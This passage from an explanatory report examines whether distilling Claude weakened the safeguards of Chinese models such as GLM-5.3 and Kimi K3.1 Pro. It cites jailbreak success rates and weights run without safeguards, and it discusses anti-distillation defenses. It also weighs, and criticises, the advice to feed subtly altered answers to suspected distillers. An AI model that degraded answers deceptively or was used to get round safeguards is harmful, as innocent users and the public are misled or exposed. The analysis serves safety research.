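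Anthropic's own researchers then tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. This supports Anthropic's October claim that Z.ai's protections did not match the model's abilities, but not the September claim, because the study included no version of GLM-5.3 trained without the American models' answers.

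Like Claude's classifiers, Z.ai's screening and monitoring protect only the developer's own service. Someone who downloads Z.ai's weights can run the model without these safeguards. This is because Z.ai published the weights, and it would be true even if Z.ai had never distilled another company's model.

### Distillation or the companies' own training?

Distillation alone does not easily explain the differences between the accused companies' models. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai of the same practice, yet GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the DeepSeek and Kimi models in CAISI's test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct harmful requests. The companies' own safety training is an obvious possible explanation, although they may also have copied different amounts of data from different models.

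Kimi K3.1 Pro is a problem for any strong version of Anthropic's claim. Moonshot's links to Claude are among the best documented of any company's, and earlier Kimi models often identified themselves as Claude. If K3.1 Pro also learned from Claude, distillation did not prevent it from refusing direct harmful requests. It may have copied Claude's refusals, or Moonshot may have trained it to refuse. Its refusals break down under attack, which is consistent with either explanation.

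DeepSeek's own training may also be one reason its models resist jailbreaks poorly, since the company rewarded R1 for harmlessness only near the end of training. Other companies may have done much more, but few publish enough detail to compare them.

The timing makes attribution even harder. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the campaigns for which Anthropic gives dates took place in June and July. Much of the data from those campaigns probably arrived too late to affect the model CAISI tested.

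One of the accused companies could find out whether distillation weakened its own model's safeguards by training two copies of the same starting model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and then giving both the same safety training. If the copy trained on Claude's answers refused fewer harmful requests, distillation would be the cause. If both refused equally few, the company's safety training would be the more likely problem. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the released models because they don't have the training data.

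### How well do the defenses work?

In October, Anthropic announced new defenses against distillation that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the company's claim that, according to early evidence, distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

Even a 99% cut could leave enough data for distillation. If the cut applied to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million would remain, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six R1 students. A 90% cut would leave 15 million. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the reduction in data or reasoning tokens rather than exchanges, and its methods protect the reasoning, which is probably the most useful part. Companies can also switch to another developer's model.

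Restricting access to Claude's reasoning has drawbacks for safety research and for the student. Users who see only a summary can't fully check how Claude reached an answer, and a company that still manages to distill Claude's answers will get less of the reasoning behind its refusals. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* found that refusals made an R1 student safer only when they came with an explanation. Hiding Claude's reasoning could therefore make it harder to copy its caution along with its skills.

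The defenses can also affect legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but adds that Anthropic may charge for a legitimate request even when it blocks the answer. At a rate of 0.1%, a hypothetical service with 100 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them.

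### Should developers give suspected distillers worse answers?

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers so that the copied data becomes less useful.

A subtly altered answer could be worse than a refusal for a customer who is writing software or checking a medical question, because the customer may rely on it, whereas someone whose request is blocked knows that something went wrong and can complain. The developer would also be deceiving a person who had done nothing wrong.

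Rerouting makes such mistakes more likely to hurt bystanders. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests, an altered answer would have gone to an ordinary Kimi customer even if Anthropic had correctly identified the account as a distiller's. The more accurately a developer identified Moonshot's accounts, the more of these customers would get bad answers.

Altered answers could also make the student less safe. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics solutions with reasoning shortcuts weakened refusal much more than training on solutions without them. A developer that degrades its model's reasoning to protect its business might therefore help produce a copy that is less capable but more likely to comply with harmful requests.

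In principle, a developer could use the same effect to make copies safer. In Tang and Yen's experiments, student models became more cautious when trained on a harm-avoiding teacher's correct answers to ordinary science questions. A developer could therefore send suspected distillers correct answers from an especially cautious version of its model. Legitimate users would lose much less if the developer flagged them by mistake. But the effect varied greatly between students in those experiments, and it might not survive the other training that a large company gives its models.

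The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies also use quality checks to detect answers that a developer has deliberately altered. An alteration has to be small enough to pass these checks but large enough to spoil the training data. A company that notices it can discard the affected answers or collect more from elsewhere.

Refusing dangerous requests from everyone avoids the deception. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the attempt much less effective. Z.ai's employees turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker. A classifier can therefore keep dangerous answers out of a student's training data even though the student can't copy the classifier, but only if other capable models are equally well protected. If Anthropic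 is right that general reasoning data can raise a student's biological and cyber abilities, blocking answers on those subjects will stop only part of the transfer.
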